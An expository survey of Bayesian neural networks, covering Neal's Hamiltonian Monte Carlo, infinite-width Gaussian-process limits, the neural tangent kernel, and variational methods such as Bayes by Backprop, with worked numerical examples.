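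The energy was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.875²/2 + 0.469²/2 = 0.493. It fell by about 0.007, so the acceptance probability is 1. If the energy had risen by 0.5, the probability would have been e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

One step has moved the weight only an eighth of a unit, but the momentum carries over to the next. After six steps q is −0.994, on the opposite side of the distribution. The energy error reaches −0.031 along the way and is back to −0.0004 by the sixth step. Exact motion would conserve energy, so every proposal would be accepted. Leapfrog motion is inexact, but its error tends to oscillate instead of building up, which is why HMC can propose distant points and still accept most of them. Neal found the same behaviour in an image classifier with 239,370 weights and biases, where the error in H stayed within a range of about 0.3 over a hundred steps.

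### Sampling the decay constants

MacKay had set the decay constants by maximising the evidence. Neal samples them along with the weights, so the predictions also average over uncertainty about the constants. He draws the constants by Gibbs sampling, which samples one group of unknowns directly from its distribution given the current values of all the others.

Let τ be the prior precision (one over the variance) of a group of k weights, the quantity MacKay called α. Rasmussen, who used Neal's implementation, gives τ a Gamma distribution with mean μ and shape a:

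p(τ) ∝ τ^(a/2 − 1) exp(−aτ/2μ)

Multiplying this by the Gaussian prior for the k weights yields another Gamma distribution, with shape a + k and mean

(a + k) / (a/μ + Σᵢ wᵢ²)

A computer can sample from this distribution directly. Rasmussen set μ = 400 and a = 0.5 for several groups, which corresponds to a typical weight of 0.05. This prior is so vague that ten weights are enough to override it. If the squares of a group's ten weights currently sum to 2.5, the new mean is 10.5/2.501, or about 4.2, and the typical weight is about 0.5.

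With a vague prior, the mean is close to k/Σwᵢ², the formula that MacKay had shown to impose far too much decay. It is harmless here because the weights are sampled from the posterior, not fixed at its peak. A weight that the data leave undetermined is zero at the peak, so it counts towards k but adds nothing to the sum of squares. When the same weight is sampled, it adds 1/τ to the sum on average, which offsets its contribution to k.

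MacKay's objection also does not touch the way Neal handled the noise level in a companion conference paper, *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*. He integrated it out exactly, which for n training cases with c outputs each gives a likelihood proportional to

(s₀ + Σₙ |yₙ − f(xₙ; w)|²)^(−(m₀ + nc)/2)

where f is the network's output and s₀ and m₀ describe the prior for the noise. A sampler never looks for the peak of the resulting posterior.

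### Step sizes

The curvature of U limits the size of the leapfrog step ε. In a direction where U has second derivative λ, the simulated motion is stable only if ε is below 2/√λ. This limit is 2 in the worked example. For a weight that the data determine to within a standard deviation of 0.1, λ is 100 and the limit is 0.2. A step of 0.5 would then make the energy grow without bound, and the sampler would reject the move.

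Neal therefore gives each weight its own step size, based on a rough estimate of the second derivative. A weight from an input with large values needs a small step because a slight change to the weight changes the output a lot. If the input is ten times larger, the second derivative is about a hundred times larger, so the step should be ten times smaller.

For weights out of a hidden unit, the estimate requires the typical size of that unit's output. Neal calculates how large the output would be if the weights had sizes typical of the current decay constants. Measuring it on the training cases would make the step sizes depend on the current weights, and the sampling would be incorrect. The proof that HMC samples from the posterior requires every trajectory to be reversible, meaning that the same steps with the momentum reversed lead back to the start. If the step sizes depended on the current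 weights, the return trajectory would use different steps and end somewhere else. Because Neal's step sizes depend on the decay constants, those constants must stay fixed during the trajectory, which is his main reason for updating them separately.

A drawback of updating the weights and decay constants separately is that the decay constants cannot be adjusted to the weights until a trajectory ends. Rasmussen used fairly short trajectories of 200 steps and kept most of the momentum from one to the next. Each new momentum was 0.95 times the old one plus 0.31 times a random draw, so the weights continued in roughly the same direction while the decay constants were updated more often. In 2022 Neal still listed the choice between separate and joint updates as an open problem.

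### Networks larger than the data seem to warrant

In MacKay's robot arm problem, the evidence had favoured 10 to 12 hidden units. Neal objects to limiting the size of a network. He argues that the true function is seldom a sum of three tanh curves, so a network with three hidden units is an unreasonable model however little data there is. A network with many units can approximate any function closely, and although it would overfit badly if trained by maximum likelihood, averaging over the posterior should prevent this. On this view, the size of the network depends on the computer's speed rather than the amount of data.

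The effect of adding hidden units depends on the prior. If the output weights keep the same prior variance while the hidden units increase from 10 to 1,000, the typical output grows tenfold, so the larger network represents a different belief about the function. Neal makes the variance inversely proportional to the number of units, so the distribution over functions converges as the network grows (to a Gaussian process, if the weights have Gaussian priors). Additional units then add detail without making extreme functions more probable.

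In his thesis, Neal tested this on synthetic and real data and obtained good results from large networks on small data sets. He also found that HMC worked better than simple random walks and that automatic relevance determination effectively identified the useful inputs. However, he limits the claim about overfitting to cases where the model and prior are set up correctly, and he considers it prudent to hold some data back for validation.

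### Tests from 1992 to 2003

The 1992 report tested the method on one problem, where it gave good predictions and indicated how uncertain they were. Neal combined HMC with simulated annealing, which first samples from a flattened version of the posterior and then gradually restores its true shape, so that the chain reaches a good region sooner. The conference paper dropped annealing and tried omitting the accept-or-reject step, as many samplers for large networks did two decades later.

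Rasmussen's comparison was broader and included MacKay's method. It used five tasks, such as predicting the price of a car or the performance of a computer, with 80 to 256 training cases and about as many test cases. To see how the methods performed with less data, Rasmussen also divided each training set into halves, quarters and eighths, which made 15 training sets per task, including the full set. The networks in the Monte Carlo runs had one layer of tanh units and at least as many parameters as training cases.

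The Monte Carlo runs took one hour on each of the smallest training sets and eight hours on each full one, on a 200 MHz processor. Before sampling began, Rasmussen held the prior variances at 1 for 1,000 leapfrog steps, because otherwise the chain could spend a long time with very small weights and variances. He then discarded the first third of the sampled networks and averaged the predictions of the rest. He chose all the settings in advance from intuition and toy problems, and none needed adjusting for a particular task.

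There were four competitors. The first, the evidence framework with automatic relevance determination, trained up to about 1,000 networks per run and averaged the 20% with the highest evidence, up to 100 networks. The second, a careful version of conventional practice, chose the network size and weight decay by validation error and averaged ten networks. The third, MARS, fits piecewise curves instead of neural networks. The fourth, a Gaussian process, predicts directly from a distribution over functions. The scores below are geometric means of the squared error over all tasks and training-set sizes, scaled so that 1 equals the variance of the test outcomes.

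| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.283 |
| Gaussian process | 0.304 |
| Conventional networks | 0.339 |
| Evidence framework | 0.364 |
| MARS | 0.371 |

The Monte Carlo error was 22% lower than the evidence framework's and 17% lower than that of conventional networks. The advantage was clearest on the smallest training sets. No method did well on every task, but Monte Carlo was never far behind the best. MARS came last even though Rasmussen had used the test errors to pick the better of its two variants.

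Computing time may explain part of the gap between the two Bayesian methods, since the evidence framework had at most an hour per run. Rasmussen also left out MacKay's correction for equivalent peaks. In large networks the Gaussians around different peaks overlap, so multiplying by the number of peaks counts the same region repeatedly and can greatly inflate the evidence. Still, ten conventionally trained networks, chosen by validation error, beat the Bayesian method that relied on a Gaussian. The comparison covers only the accuracy of the mean prediction, not whether the spread of the sampled networks gave reliable error bars.

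In 2003, Neal and Zhang won a feature-selection challenge on classification problems with a very large number of inputs per case. Their entry combined Bayesian neural networks with Dirichlet diffusion trees, a Bayesian method that arranges cases in a hierarchy of clusters, so the win does not show how much the networks contributed. Neal cites this work among the problems of "moderate scale" on which HMC works very well.

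### How far the exact method had reached by 2022

Neal has distributed his software since 1995, and in April 2022 he released a version that runs on graphics cards and handles convolutional networks, the standard type for images. It includes several ways to speed up HMC without giving up exactness. One compares average probabilities over a "window" of states at each end of the trajectory, which smooths out rapid oscillations in the energy and reduces rejections. Another splits a leapfrog step into K smaller ones that each use a different 1/K of the training data. If the data set is large and repetitive, this allows more movement per pass through it. Early in a run, before the chain has reached the posterior, it can also skip the accept-or-reject test, as long as exact updates follow.

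Neal tried the software on two problems, using a single graphics card. The smaller task was to predict from 1,776 features whether a molecule produces a biological response, with 3,000 training cases and 751 validation cases. The features fell into six groups with visibly different properties, so he gave each group its own initial hidden layer and let the decay constants adapt to the relevance of each group and of the inputs within it. The network had 17,457 parameters, nearly six for every training case. A run of 4,000 iterations, each with 2,500 leapfrog steps, took ten hours.

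Neal compared predictions from single iterations of the chain with averages over 5, 25, 250 and 1,000 iterations. The squared error of an averaged prediction is never higher than the mean squared error of the individual predictions, but it is only slightly lower if successive networks are nearly identical. An improvement from longer averages therefore suggests that the chain is moving between networks whose predictions differ.

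The larger task was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Neal trained on 45,000 images and held out 5,000 for validation. Three of the network's hidden layers were convolutional and the other four were fully connected, which made 239,370 parameters in all. Each iteration went through the training images 200 times, so 500 iterations made 100,000 passes and took 11 days. Conventional training typically needs a few hundred passes at most.

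Only the last 200 of the 500 iterations were exact, because Neal left out the accept-or-reject stage for the first 300. His longest averages covered 250 iterations, so they included at least 50 inexact ones. He plotted validation error rates between roughly 28% and 38%, when conventional networks had been below 10% for years. The gap shows how far exact sampling on one card was from competitive image classification, but it does not measure how much accuracy Bayesian averaging itself loses, because his network was small and unusual in design.

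MCMC is guaranteed to give the right answer only in the limit of an infinitely long run. In a finite run, a chain may appear to have converged while missing parts of the posterior. This does no harm if the missed parts are equivalent peaks that give the same predictions, but stable training and validation errors can't show that the chain has covered the parts that would predict differently.

In further work, Neal wanted to find problems of moderate size where Bayesian networks predict better with an acceptable amount of computation. He also wanted to use computationally intensive runs to learn how Bayesian methods behave on larger problems, even where nobody would use them in practice. Another group had run HMC on 512 specialised processors in 2021, but with the width of the prior fixed in advance. Neal hoped to revisit that group's results with better step sizes and a prior that could adapt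 to the data.

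## Infinitely wide networks as Gaussian processes, from 1994

Neal advised using as many hidden units as the computer can handle, so it matters what the prior implies for very large networks. A prior over weights is hard to interpret directly, because people have beliefs about the function, such as that nearby inputs should give similar outputs, but not about individual weights in the middle of a network. In a technical report, Neal (1994) worked out which distribution over functions such a prior implies as the number of hidden units grows. With Gaussian priors, that distribution approaches a Gaussian process.

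A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean at each input, which is zero here, and its covariance function, or kernel, k(x, x′), specify it completely. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′.

### The central limit argument

Take the network y(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ(x) with N hidden units and a bounded activation such as tanh. All weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero, and every hidden unit has the same prior for its incoming weights. Grosse (2021), in *Infinite Limits and Overparameterization*, derives the limit roughly as follows:

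1. The mean output at any input is zero, because each vⱼ has mean zero and is independent of hⱼ(x).
2. The variance of the output is σ_b² + Nσ_v² E[h(x)²], where σ_b² and σ_v² are the prior variances of b and of each vⱼ. This grows with N unless σ_v² shrinks, so one sets σ_v² = ω²/N for some constant ω.
3. The sum now consists of N independent terms with the same distribution and a finite variance. By the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as N grows, and adding the Gaussian bias b keeps it Gaussian.
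4. For several inputs at once, each hidden unit contributes a vector with one entry per input. These vectors are independent across units, so the multivariate central limit theorem makes the outputs jointly Gaussian.

The fourth step is what the definition of a Gaussian process requires. The same calculation gives the kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² E[h(x)h(x′)]

The expectation is over the incoming weights of one hidden unit. If a random unit tends to respond in the same way to two inputs, the network's outputs for them will probably be similar.

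The activation function determines how rough the functions are. For two inputs a short distance d apart, Neal gives a correlation between the outputs of about 1 − d² with smooth units such as tanh, and about 1 − d with step units, which jump from one value to another (leaving out constants). The typical difference between the outputs is proportional to the square root of one minus the correlation, so it is proportional to d for smooth units and to √d for step units. If the inputs move a hundred times closer together, the difference shrinks a hundredfold with smooth units, and the slope between the two points stays steady. With step units the difference shrinks only tenfold, so the slope becomes ten times steeper. The function is then continuous but jagged at every scale, like the path of a particle in Brownian motion. A larger prior variance on the incoming weights also gives functions with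 more wiggles.

### Williams's kernel

Neal's argument shows that the limit exists, but it leaves the kernel as an integral over the incoming weights. In 1996 Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, solved the integral for two kinds of hidden unit. The first uses the error function, an S-shaped curve very similar to tanh after rescaling. With one input, and prior variances σ_a² for the hidden biases and σ_u² for the input weights, the result is

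E[h(x)h(x′)] = (2/π) arcsin[ 2(σ_a² + σ_u²xx′) / √((1 + 2σ_a² + 2σ_u²x²)(1 + 2σ_a² + 2σ_u²x′²)) ]

Far from the origin, this approaches 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two input vectors. The limit is 1 for inputs in the same direction and −1 for inputs in opposite directions. The outputs at a distant point and its mirror image tend to have opposite signs because most S-shaped units are near one extreme at the first point and near the other extreme at the second.

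Williams's second kind of unit is a Gaussian bump with a randomly placed centre. Its kernel is the product of a factor that depends only on the distance d between the inputs and a factor that decays away from the origin. As the centres spread out, the second factor flattens and the kernel approaches the squared exponential, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the length ℓ sets how quickly the function varies. The squared exponential is a standard kernel for Gaussian processes.

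The derivation requires fixed prior variances. Averaging first over an unknown σ_v makes the output weights dependent, because one large weight makes it more likely that the others are large, and the central limit theorem then no longer applies. Williams therefore integrates out the weights exactly and leaves the variances for a second stage, which can use a sampler such as HMC. The sampler then has to explore only a few constants instead of thousands of weights.

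### A prediction from two data points

With a kernel in hand, nobody has to train a network at all. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, k* the vector of kernel values between the training inputs and a new input x*, t the vector of targets, and σ² the noise variance. The posterior for the function's value at x* is Gaussian, with

mean = k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹t

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

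These formulas are exact for the infinite network. As an example, take error-function units with σ_a² = σ_u² = 1/2, ω = 1 and no output bias. The kernel simplifies to

k(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin[ (1 + xx′) / √((2 + x²)(2 + x′²)) ]

Suppose there are two training points, with target 0 at x = 0 and target 1 at x = 2, and a noise variance of 0.01. The matrix K + σ²I has 0.343 and 0.637 on its diagonal and 0.186 off it. For a prediction at x* = 1, the vector k* is (0.268, 0.500) and the prior variance is 0.465. Multiplying k*ᵀ by the inverse matrix gives the weights 0.420 and 0.662 for the two targets, so

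mean = 0.420 × 0 + 0.662 × 1 = 0.66

variance = 0.465 − (0.420 × 0.268 + 0.662 × 0.500) = 0.021

The data reduce the standard deviation from 0.68 to 0.15. At x* = −2, on the side with no data, the mean is −0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.42. The prediction there is negative because the prior gives the values at −2 and 2 a covariance of −1/3. Someone with no reason to expect opposite signs on opposite sides of the origin should use a different prior. This assumption is easier to see in the kernel than in the variances of the weights.

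The slowest step is solving a system with one equation per training point. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of points, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. MacKay's method was cubic in the number of weights, so the infinite network replaces a limit on network size with a limit on dataset size. Grosse puts the practical limit for most exact methods of this type at a few thousand points, though *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle, 2022) cites a 2019 implementation on graphics cards that reached a million.

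### MacKay's question about the bathwater

A finite network can adapt a hidden unit to detect a useful pattern in the inputs and then rely on that unit heavily. The infinite network loses this ability, which is partly why it is easy to compute with. With ω = 1, a typical output weight is 0.1 in a network with 100 hidden units and 0.01 in one with 10,000, and in the limit no single unit has any effect on the output. The infinite network's kernel is an average over all the units that the prior allows, and it stays the same whatever the targets are. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal called the limit disappointing because of this loss.

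The outputs of a network also become independent of one another as its width goes to infinity. The prior gives two outputs independent weights on the hidden units they share, so their covariance is zero at any width. In a finite network they can still be dependent, because a hidden unit with a strong response makes both outputs vary more. In the infinite limit the outputs are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance implies independence. In MacKay's robot arm problem, the two coordinates of the hand depend on the same joint angles, but an infinitely wide network with fixed prior variances would learn nothing about one coordinate from readings of the other.

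Many researchers moved from neural networks to Gaussian processes, a shift that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says Neal's result set off. Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Kernel Learning*, add that by the late 1990s people had tired of choosing architectures, activation functions and penalties without a principle to guide them. They quote MacKay's question from 1998: "Have we thrown the baby out with the bathwater?" MacKay was concerned because networks could discover representations of high-dimensional data, whereas Gaussian processes with the popular kernels mostly just smoothed the data.

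Wilson and colleagues tried to restore feature learning by passing the inputs through a deep network g before they reach the kernel, which becomes k(g(x), g(x′)). They chose the network's weights and the kernel's constants together by maximising the evidence. The results below are root mean squared errors on three of their regression tasks, so lower is better.

| Data set | Cases | Gaussian process, squared exponential | Gaussian process, best kernel | Deep network | Deep kernel |
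|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinsons | 5,875 | 3.94 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Kin40k | 40,000 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| CT slices | 53,500 | 7.13 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The squared exponential kernel did far worse than the deep network on all three tasks, but much of that gap came from the choice of kernel. A more flexible kernel, with no learned features, beat the deep network on Parkinsons and Kin40k. The deep kernel had the lowest error on Kin40k and CT slices, so learned features helped on some problems, though less than the comparison with the squared exponential suggests. The deep kernel method is also only partly Bayesian, because it averages over functions of the features but picks a single setting for the thousands of weights that produce them. This goes against MacKay's advice to maximise over only a few variables.

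### Deep networks and finite widths

Neal's proof covered one hidden layer. Jaehoon Lee and colleagues extended the analysis to many layers in a 2017 paper, *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, by applying the central limit theorem to each layer in turn. If the inputs to one layer form a Gaussian process with kernel k_ℓ, the inputs to the next have the kernel

k_(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² E[φ(z)φ(z′)]

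where φ is the activation function and z and z′ are Gaussian, with variances and covariance given by k_ℓ. One can therefore compute the kernel of a deep network by repeating a single formula.

A weight prior that seems reasonable in a shallow network can imply an implausible prior over functions in a deep one, because every layer changes the correlations between outputs for different inputs. With step units that output −1 or 1 and no biases, each layer changes a correlation ρ into (2/π) arcsin ρ. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 at one layer have correlations of 0.71, 0.51, 0.34 and 0.22 at the next four. After many layers, the outputs for similar inputs are almost uncorrelated. Other choices of activation and variance push all correlations towards 1, so the function is almost constant. Grosse, summarising 2016 work by Ben Poole and colleagues, recommends variances on the boundary between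 these two regimes.

Because the units in a deeper layer share the same inputs, they become independent only in the limit, which makes a rigorous proof harder than the layer-by-layer argument suggests. Matthews and colleagues gave one for any fixed number of hidden layers in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They also compared exact Gaussian process predictions with those of finite Bayesian networks, computed with long MCMC runs, and found close agreement on five of six data sets. They recommend that researchers in Bayesian deep learning routinely compare their results with these Gaussian processes. An approximation for a finite network that needs heavy computation is hard to justify if it does no better than an exact calculation for an infinite one.

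Williams had run a smaller comparison in 1996, with one input and data drawn from the Gaussian process itself. Finite networks generally needed hundreds of hidden units to predict about as well as the infinite one, though ten seemed enough for some data sets. The central limit theorem suggests that the discrepancy shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many units.

Both comparisons used small problems because MCMC was too slow for larger ones. The theorem also assumes that the set of inputs stays fixed as the width grows, but in practice there are often far more data points than units in a layer. Neal's network for CIFAR-10 had between 32 and 128 units in each fully connected hidden layer and was trained on 45,000 images. The limit determines the prior over functions for a very wide network with independent, finite-variance weights, but it does not establish that the posterior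 of a network like Neal's is close to that of a Gaussian process.

### The neural tangent kernel

In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler derived a different infinite-width limit, for networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. It uses the neural tangent kernel,

Θ(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂y(x)/∂wᵢ)(∂y(x′)/∂wᵢ)

which measures how much a training step that changes the output at x′ also changes the output at x. In an ordinary network Θ depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. In the limit, with a small enough learning rate, it does neither. Grosse explains that the distance the weights have to move to fit the data shrinks to zero as the width grows, so the slopes in the formula stay as they were at the start. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are those slopes.

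If training minimises the squared error and runs until it fits the targets t exactly, the final function is

y_∞(x) = y₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (t − y₀(X))

where X stands for the training inputs and y₀ is the random function that the network computed before training. Averaged over random starts, y₀ drops out. What remains is the Gaussian process mean from the two-point example, with Θ in place of k and no noise term.

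The relation to the Bayesian limit depends on which weights are trained. If only the output weights are trained, the slopes are the hidden activations, and Θ reduces to the kernel in Neal's limit, apart from scaling. Juengermann and colleagues explain that each trained network is then a sample from the Gaussian process posterior. If all the layers are trained, Θ gains further terms from the earlier layers, and the spread of the trained networks, which deep ensembles use to measure uncertainty, does not correspond to a proper Bayesian posterior.

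Neither kernel adapts to the targets, so neither limit includes learned features. Grosse reports that finite networks follow the linear description if they are wider than usual, though not extremely wide, and are trained with small steps that each use all the data. Networks trained this way still fell short of the best results in 2021, so Grosse infers that successful networks are probably more than linear models with random features.

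### Weight priors that keep hidden features

In his 1994 report, Neal had proposed a way to keep hidden features. The Gaussian limit depends on output weights with a finite variance, so he replaced their prior with a stable distribution whose tails are too heavy for a finite variance. A symmetric distribution is stable with index s if the sum of N independent draws, divided by N^(1/s), has the same distribution as one draw. The Gaussian has s = 2. The Cauchy distribution has s = 1, so the average of a thousand Cauchy draws is as variable as a single draw. If the width of the prior shrinks as N^(−1/s), where N is now the number of hidden units, the network again has a well-defined limit.

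The largest output weight tends to shrink as the network widens under a Gaussian prior, but not under a Cauchy prior. With N hidden units and a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1/√N, its median size is about 0.27 for 100 units and 0.04 for 10,000. With a Cauchy prior of width 1/N, it is about 0.92 in both cases. A few units therefore still have a noticeable effect in very wide networks, and the data can determine what those units respond to. Neal adds that several outputs can share such features if the weights from the same hidden unit are dependent. Der and Lee (2005), in *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, generalised the result to all output weights whose sums approach a stable distribution.

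Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022) reached a similar goal in deep networks by giving each hidden unit its own random variance, which all of its outgoing weights share. If no unit's variance stays large as the width grows, the limit is the ordinary Gaussian process. If some variances do stay large, the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the kernels that fit the data, which cannot happen in Neal's Gaussian limit because its kernel is fixed. In the mixture case, the outputs are also correlated, some units represent important hidden features, and the weights are compressible, meaning that one can remove most of them with little effect on the function.

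The Gaussian limit was attractive because it allowed exact calculation, but Neal sees no feasible way to compute a posterior directly from the non-Gaussian stable limits of these priors. He remarks that finite networks might be useful after all. A Bayesian neural network with learned features therefore still requires approximating an integral over a finite set of weights.

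## Variational approximations, from description length to Bayes by Backprop

MacKay fitted a Gaussian at one peak of the posterior, and Neal drew samples from the posterior. A third approach, variational inference, searches a simple family of distributions over the weights for the member closest to the posterior. This replaces the integral over the weights with an optimisation problem, which suits the gradient methods already used to train networks. The choice of family limits how accurate the approximation can be. For large networks the family is usually mean-field, which treats every weight as independent of the others.

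### Noisy weights and the length of a message

The idea reached neural networks through data compression. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights and then its errors, so that the receiver can reconstruct the outputs exactly. The best network makes the whole message shortest. A network that memorises the data leaves small errors, but its weights take many bits to describe.

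Imprecise weights take fewer bits to send. Hinton and van Camp gave each weight Gaussian noise with an adjustable variance, so training sets a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every weight. The sender uses random bits to pick a value from that Gaussian and encodes it with a prior that both sides have agreed on. Once the receiver has reconstructed the outputs, they can rerun the learning algorithm to recover μ and σ, then work out which random bits the sender used. Since the message also communicates those bits, their number is subtracted from its length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit this "bits-back" argument to Wallace in 1990.

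The average net cost of a weight is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of its distribution q from the prior p:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) log [q(w)/p(w)] dw

If the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, this becomes

KL = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − ½

in natural units, each worth 1.44 bits. With s = 1, a weight with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 costs 1.93 units, or 2.8 bits. Raising σ to 0.5 cuts the cost to 0.44 units, or 0.6 bits, and a weight whose distribution equals the prior costs nothing. But noise in the weights also increases the network's errors, and training balances the two costs.

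Hinton and van Camp tried this on a task with very little data, training a network with 521 weights on 105 cases to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements per molecule. Always guessing the average would give a relative error of 1. Of five runs, the one with the shortest message length had a relative error of 0.286 on the test cases, compared with 0.967 for the same network without noise or penalty and 0.317 for carefully tuned weight decay. The gain over weight decay was small, and a linear model reached 0.291 when they tuned its penalty on the test data.

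The objective also favored a useless solution. When they counted the full description length of the weights from the start of training, the network made all its weights equal, stored almost no information in them and predicted the average. They avoided this by counting only 5% of that length at first and raising the percentage in stages. But the useless solution still had a shorter total description length than any of the good ones. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the minimum description length principle or for their way of describing weights.

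### The evidence lower bound

The same objective follows from Bayes' rule without any sender or receiver. Let q(w) now be a distribution over all the weights. Substituting Bayes' rule into its divergence from the posterior gives

KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D)) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(D | w) − log p(w)] + log p(D)

where E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. Rearranging,

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D))

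The last term is never negative, so the sum of the first two can't exceed the log evidence. That sum is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which is the expected log-likelihood minus the divergence from the prior. The log evidence does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO reduces the divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount. Computing the ELBO requires neither the posterior nor the evidence.

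The terms of the bound are easy to calculate for a model with one weight w and output wx. Suppose the prior on w is a standard Gaussian, the noise variance is 1, and the only training point has x = 2 and target 3. Let q have μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. The expected squared error is (1 − 3)² + 2² × 0.5² = 5, so the expected log-likelihood is −½ ln 2π − 5/2 = −3.42. Subtracting the divergence between q and the prior, 0.44, gives a bound of −3.86. The exact posterior has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.45. The divergence between q and this posterior is 1.24, which is the gap between the bound and the exact log evidence of −2.62.

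### Correlated weights and general architectures

Hinton and van Camp could compute the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer, linear outputs and independent weights. In 1998 Barber and Bishop, in *Ensemble Learning for Multi-Layer Networks*, removed the restriction to independent weights. For networks with error-function hidden units, they reduced the calculation to one-dimensional numerical integrals for a Gaussian over the weights with any covariance. ("Ensemble learning" was then a name for variational inference and is unrelated to deep ensembles.)

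A full covariance matrix for k weights has k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries, so they also tried a diagonal matrix plus a few vectors that capture the strongest correlations. On the Boston Housing data, with 128 training cases and four hidden units, the version with one vector had a test error of 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the diagonal version and 0.33 for MacKay's Laplace method. Their network had 60 weights, so the one-vector version needed 120 numbers for the covariance instead of 1,830. This was a single small benchmark, but it suggested that including even a few correlations is worthwhile.

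Later work mostly gave up correlations between weights to gain generality. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) estimated the objective by random sampling, which made the method applicable to most architectures. Its gradient estimates were biased, and *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) removed the bias with an algorithm called Bayes by Backprop.

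### One update of Bayes by Backprop

The bound is hard to differentiate because it averages over weights drawn from q, and q changes as training adjusts μ and σ. The reparameterisation trick separates the randomness from μ and σ by drawing ε from a standard Gaussian and setting w = μ + σε. Because the distribution of ε is fixed, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and the chain rule gives the gradient for each draw. Writing σ = log(1 + e^ρ) and adjusting ρ keeps σ positive.

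For a mean-field Gaussian, an update with learning rate η has four steps:

1. Draw an ε for every weight and set w = μ + σε.
2. Use ordinary backpropagation to find g, the slope of −log p(D | w) − log p(w) at those weights.
3. Update the mean: μ ← μ − ηg.
4. Update the spread: ρ ← ρ − η(gε − 1/σ)/(1 + e^(−ρ)).

The term 1/σ comes from the entropy of q and pushes the spread outward, while the data and the prior usually push it inward.

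In the one-weight model, suppose the first draw is ε = 1, so that w = 1. The network outputs 2 instead of 3, and g = (2 − 3) × 2 + 1 = −1. With η = 0.1, the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.6, towards the correct 1.2. The slope for σ is −1 − 2 = −3, so σ rises from 0.50 to 0.55, away from the correct 0.45. If the draw had been ε = −1, g would have been −6 and the slope for σ would have been 6 − 2 = 4, so σ would have shrunk. The two slopes average 0.5, which is the exact value here. Slopes from individual draws are therefore right on average but very noisy, and people have given this noise as one reason for the method's poor results in large networks.

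Blundell and colleagues compared the algorithm with plain training and dropout on the MNIST handwritten digits. Dropout switches off random units during training, and others soon reinterpreted it as variational inference. The choice of prior made a large difference. With a Gaussian prior, the error rose from 1.82% to 2.04% as they widened the layers from 400 to 1,200 units. With a mixture of a wide and a very narrow Gaussian, it fell from 1.36% to 1.32%, close to dropout's 1.36% with 1,200 units. They chose the widths of the mixture using validation data. Setting them by maximising the bound, much as MacKay had set his decay constants, gave worse results, because the few prior parameters quickly adapted to the poor weights of early training and then kept the weights close to those values.

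The ratio |μ|/σ also showed which weights mattered. Removing the 75% of weights with the lowest ratios left the error of a 2.4-million-weight network at 1.24%, and removing 95% raised it only to 1.29%.

In another test, an agent had to decide which mushrooms to eat. Eating an edible mushroom earned 5 points, and eating a poisonous one earned either 5 or −35 points with equal probability. The agent averaged two draws of the weights from q and acted on the result, so it experimented more while its weights were uncertain. It soon made almost no mistakes, whereas an agent that always took the action that looked best ate nothing for about 1,000 steps.

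### What independence discards

If two weights have standard Gaussian priors and nine readings with noise variance 1 measure only their sum, the weights are correlated in the posterior. The variance is 0.105 for their sum and 2 for their difference. Keeping only the diagonal of MacKay's matrix A incorrectly gives 0.2 for both, as does mean-field inference.

Variational inference minimises a divergence that heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. The posterior here is a long, thin ridge, and a distribution that cannot tilt to align with it has to shrink to fit inside, so each weight gets a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.53.

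In a network, the same loss affects predictions in gaps between clusters of data. Many functions fit two separated clusters and disagree in between, but moving from one such function to another requires coordinated changes to several weights. Independent noise large enough to vary the function in the gap would also disturb it at the clusters. Andrew Foong and colleagues described this lack of "in-between" uncertainty in 2019. In 2020 they proved a limit for mean-field networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If three inputs lie on a line through the origin and the middle one is nearest the origin, the output variance at the middle input can't exceed the sum of the variances at the outer two. Low variance at two clusters on either side of the origin therefore forces low variance in the gap, even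 if the data barely constrain the function there.

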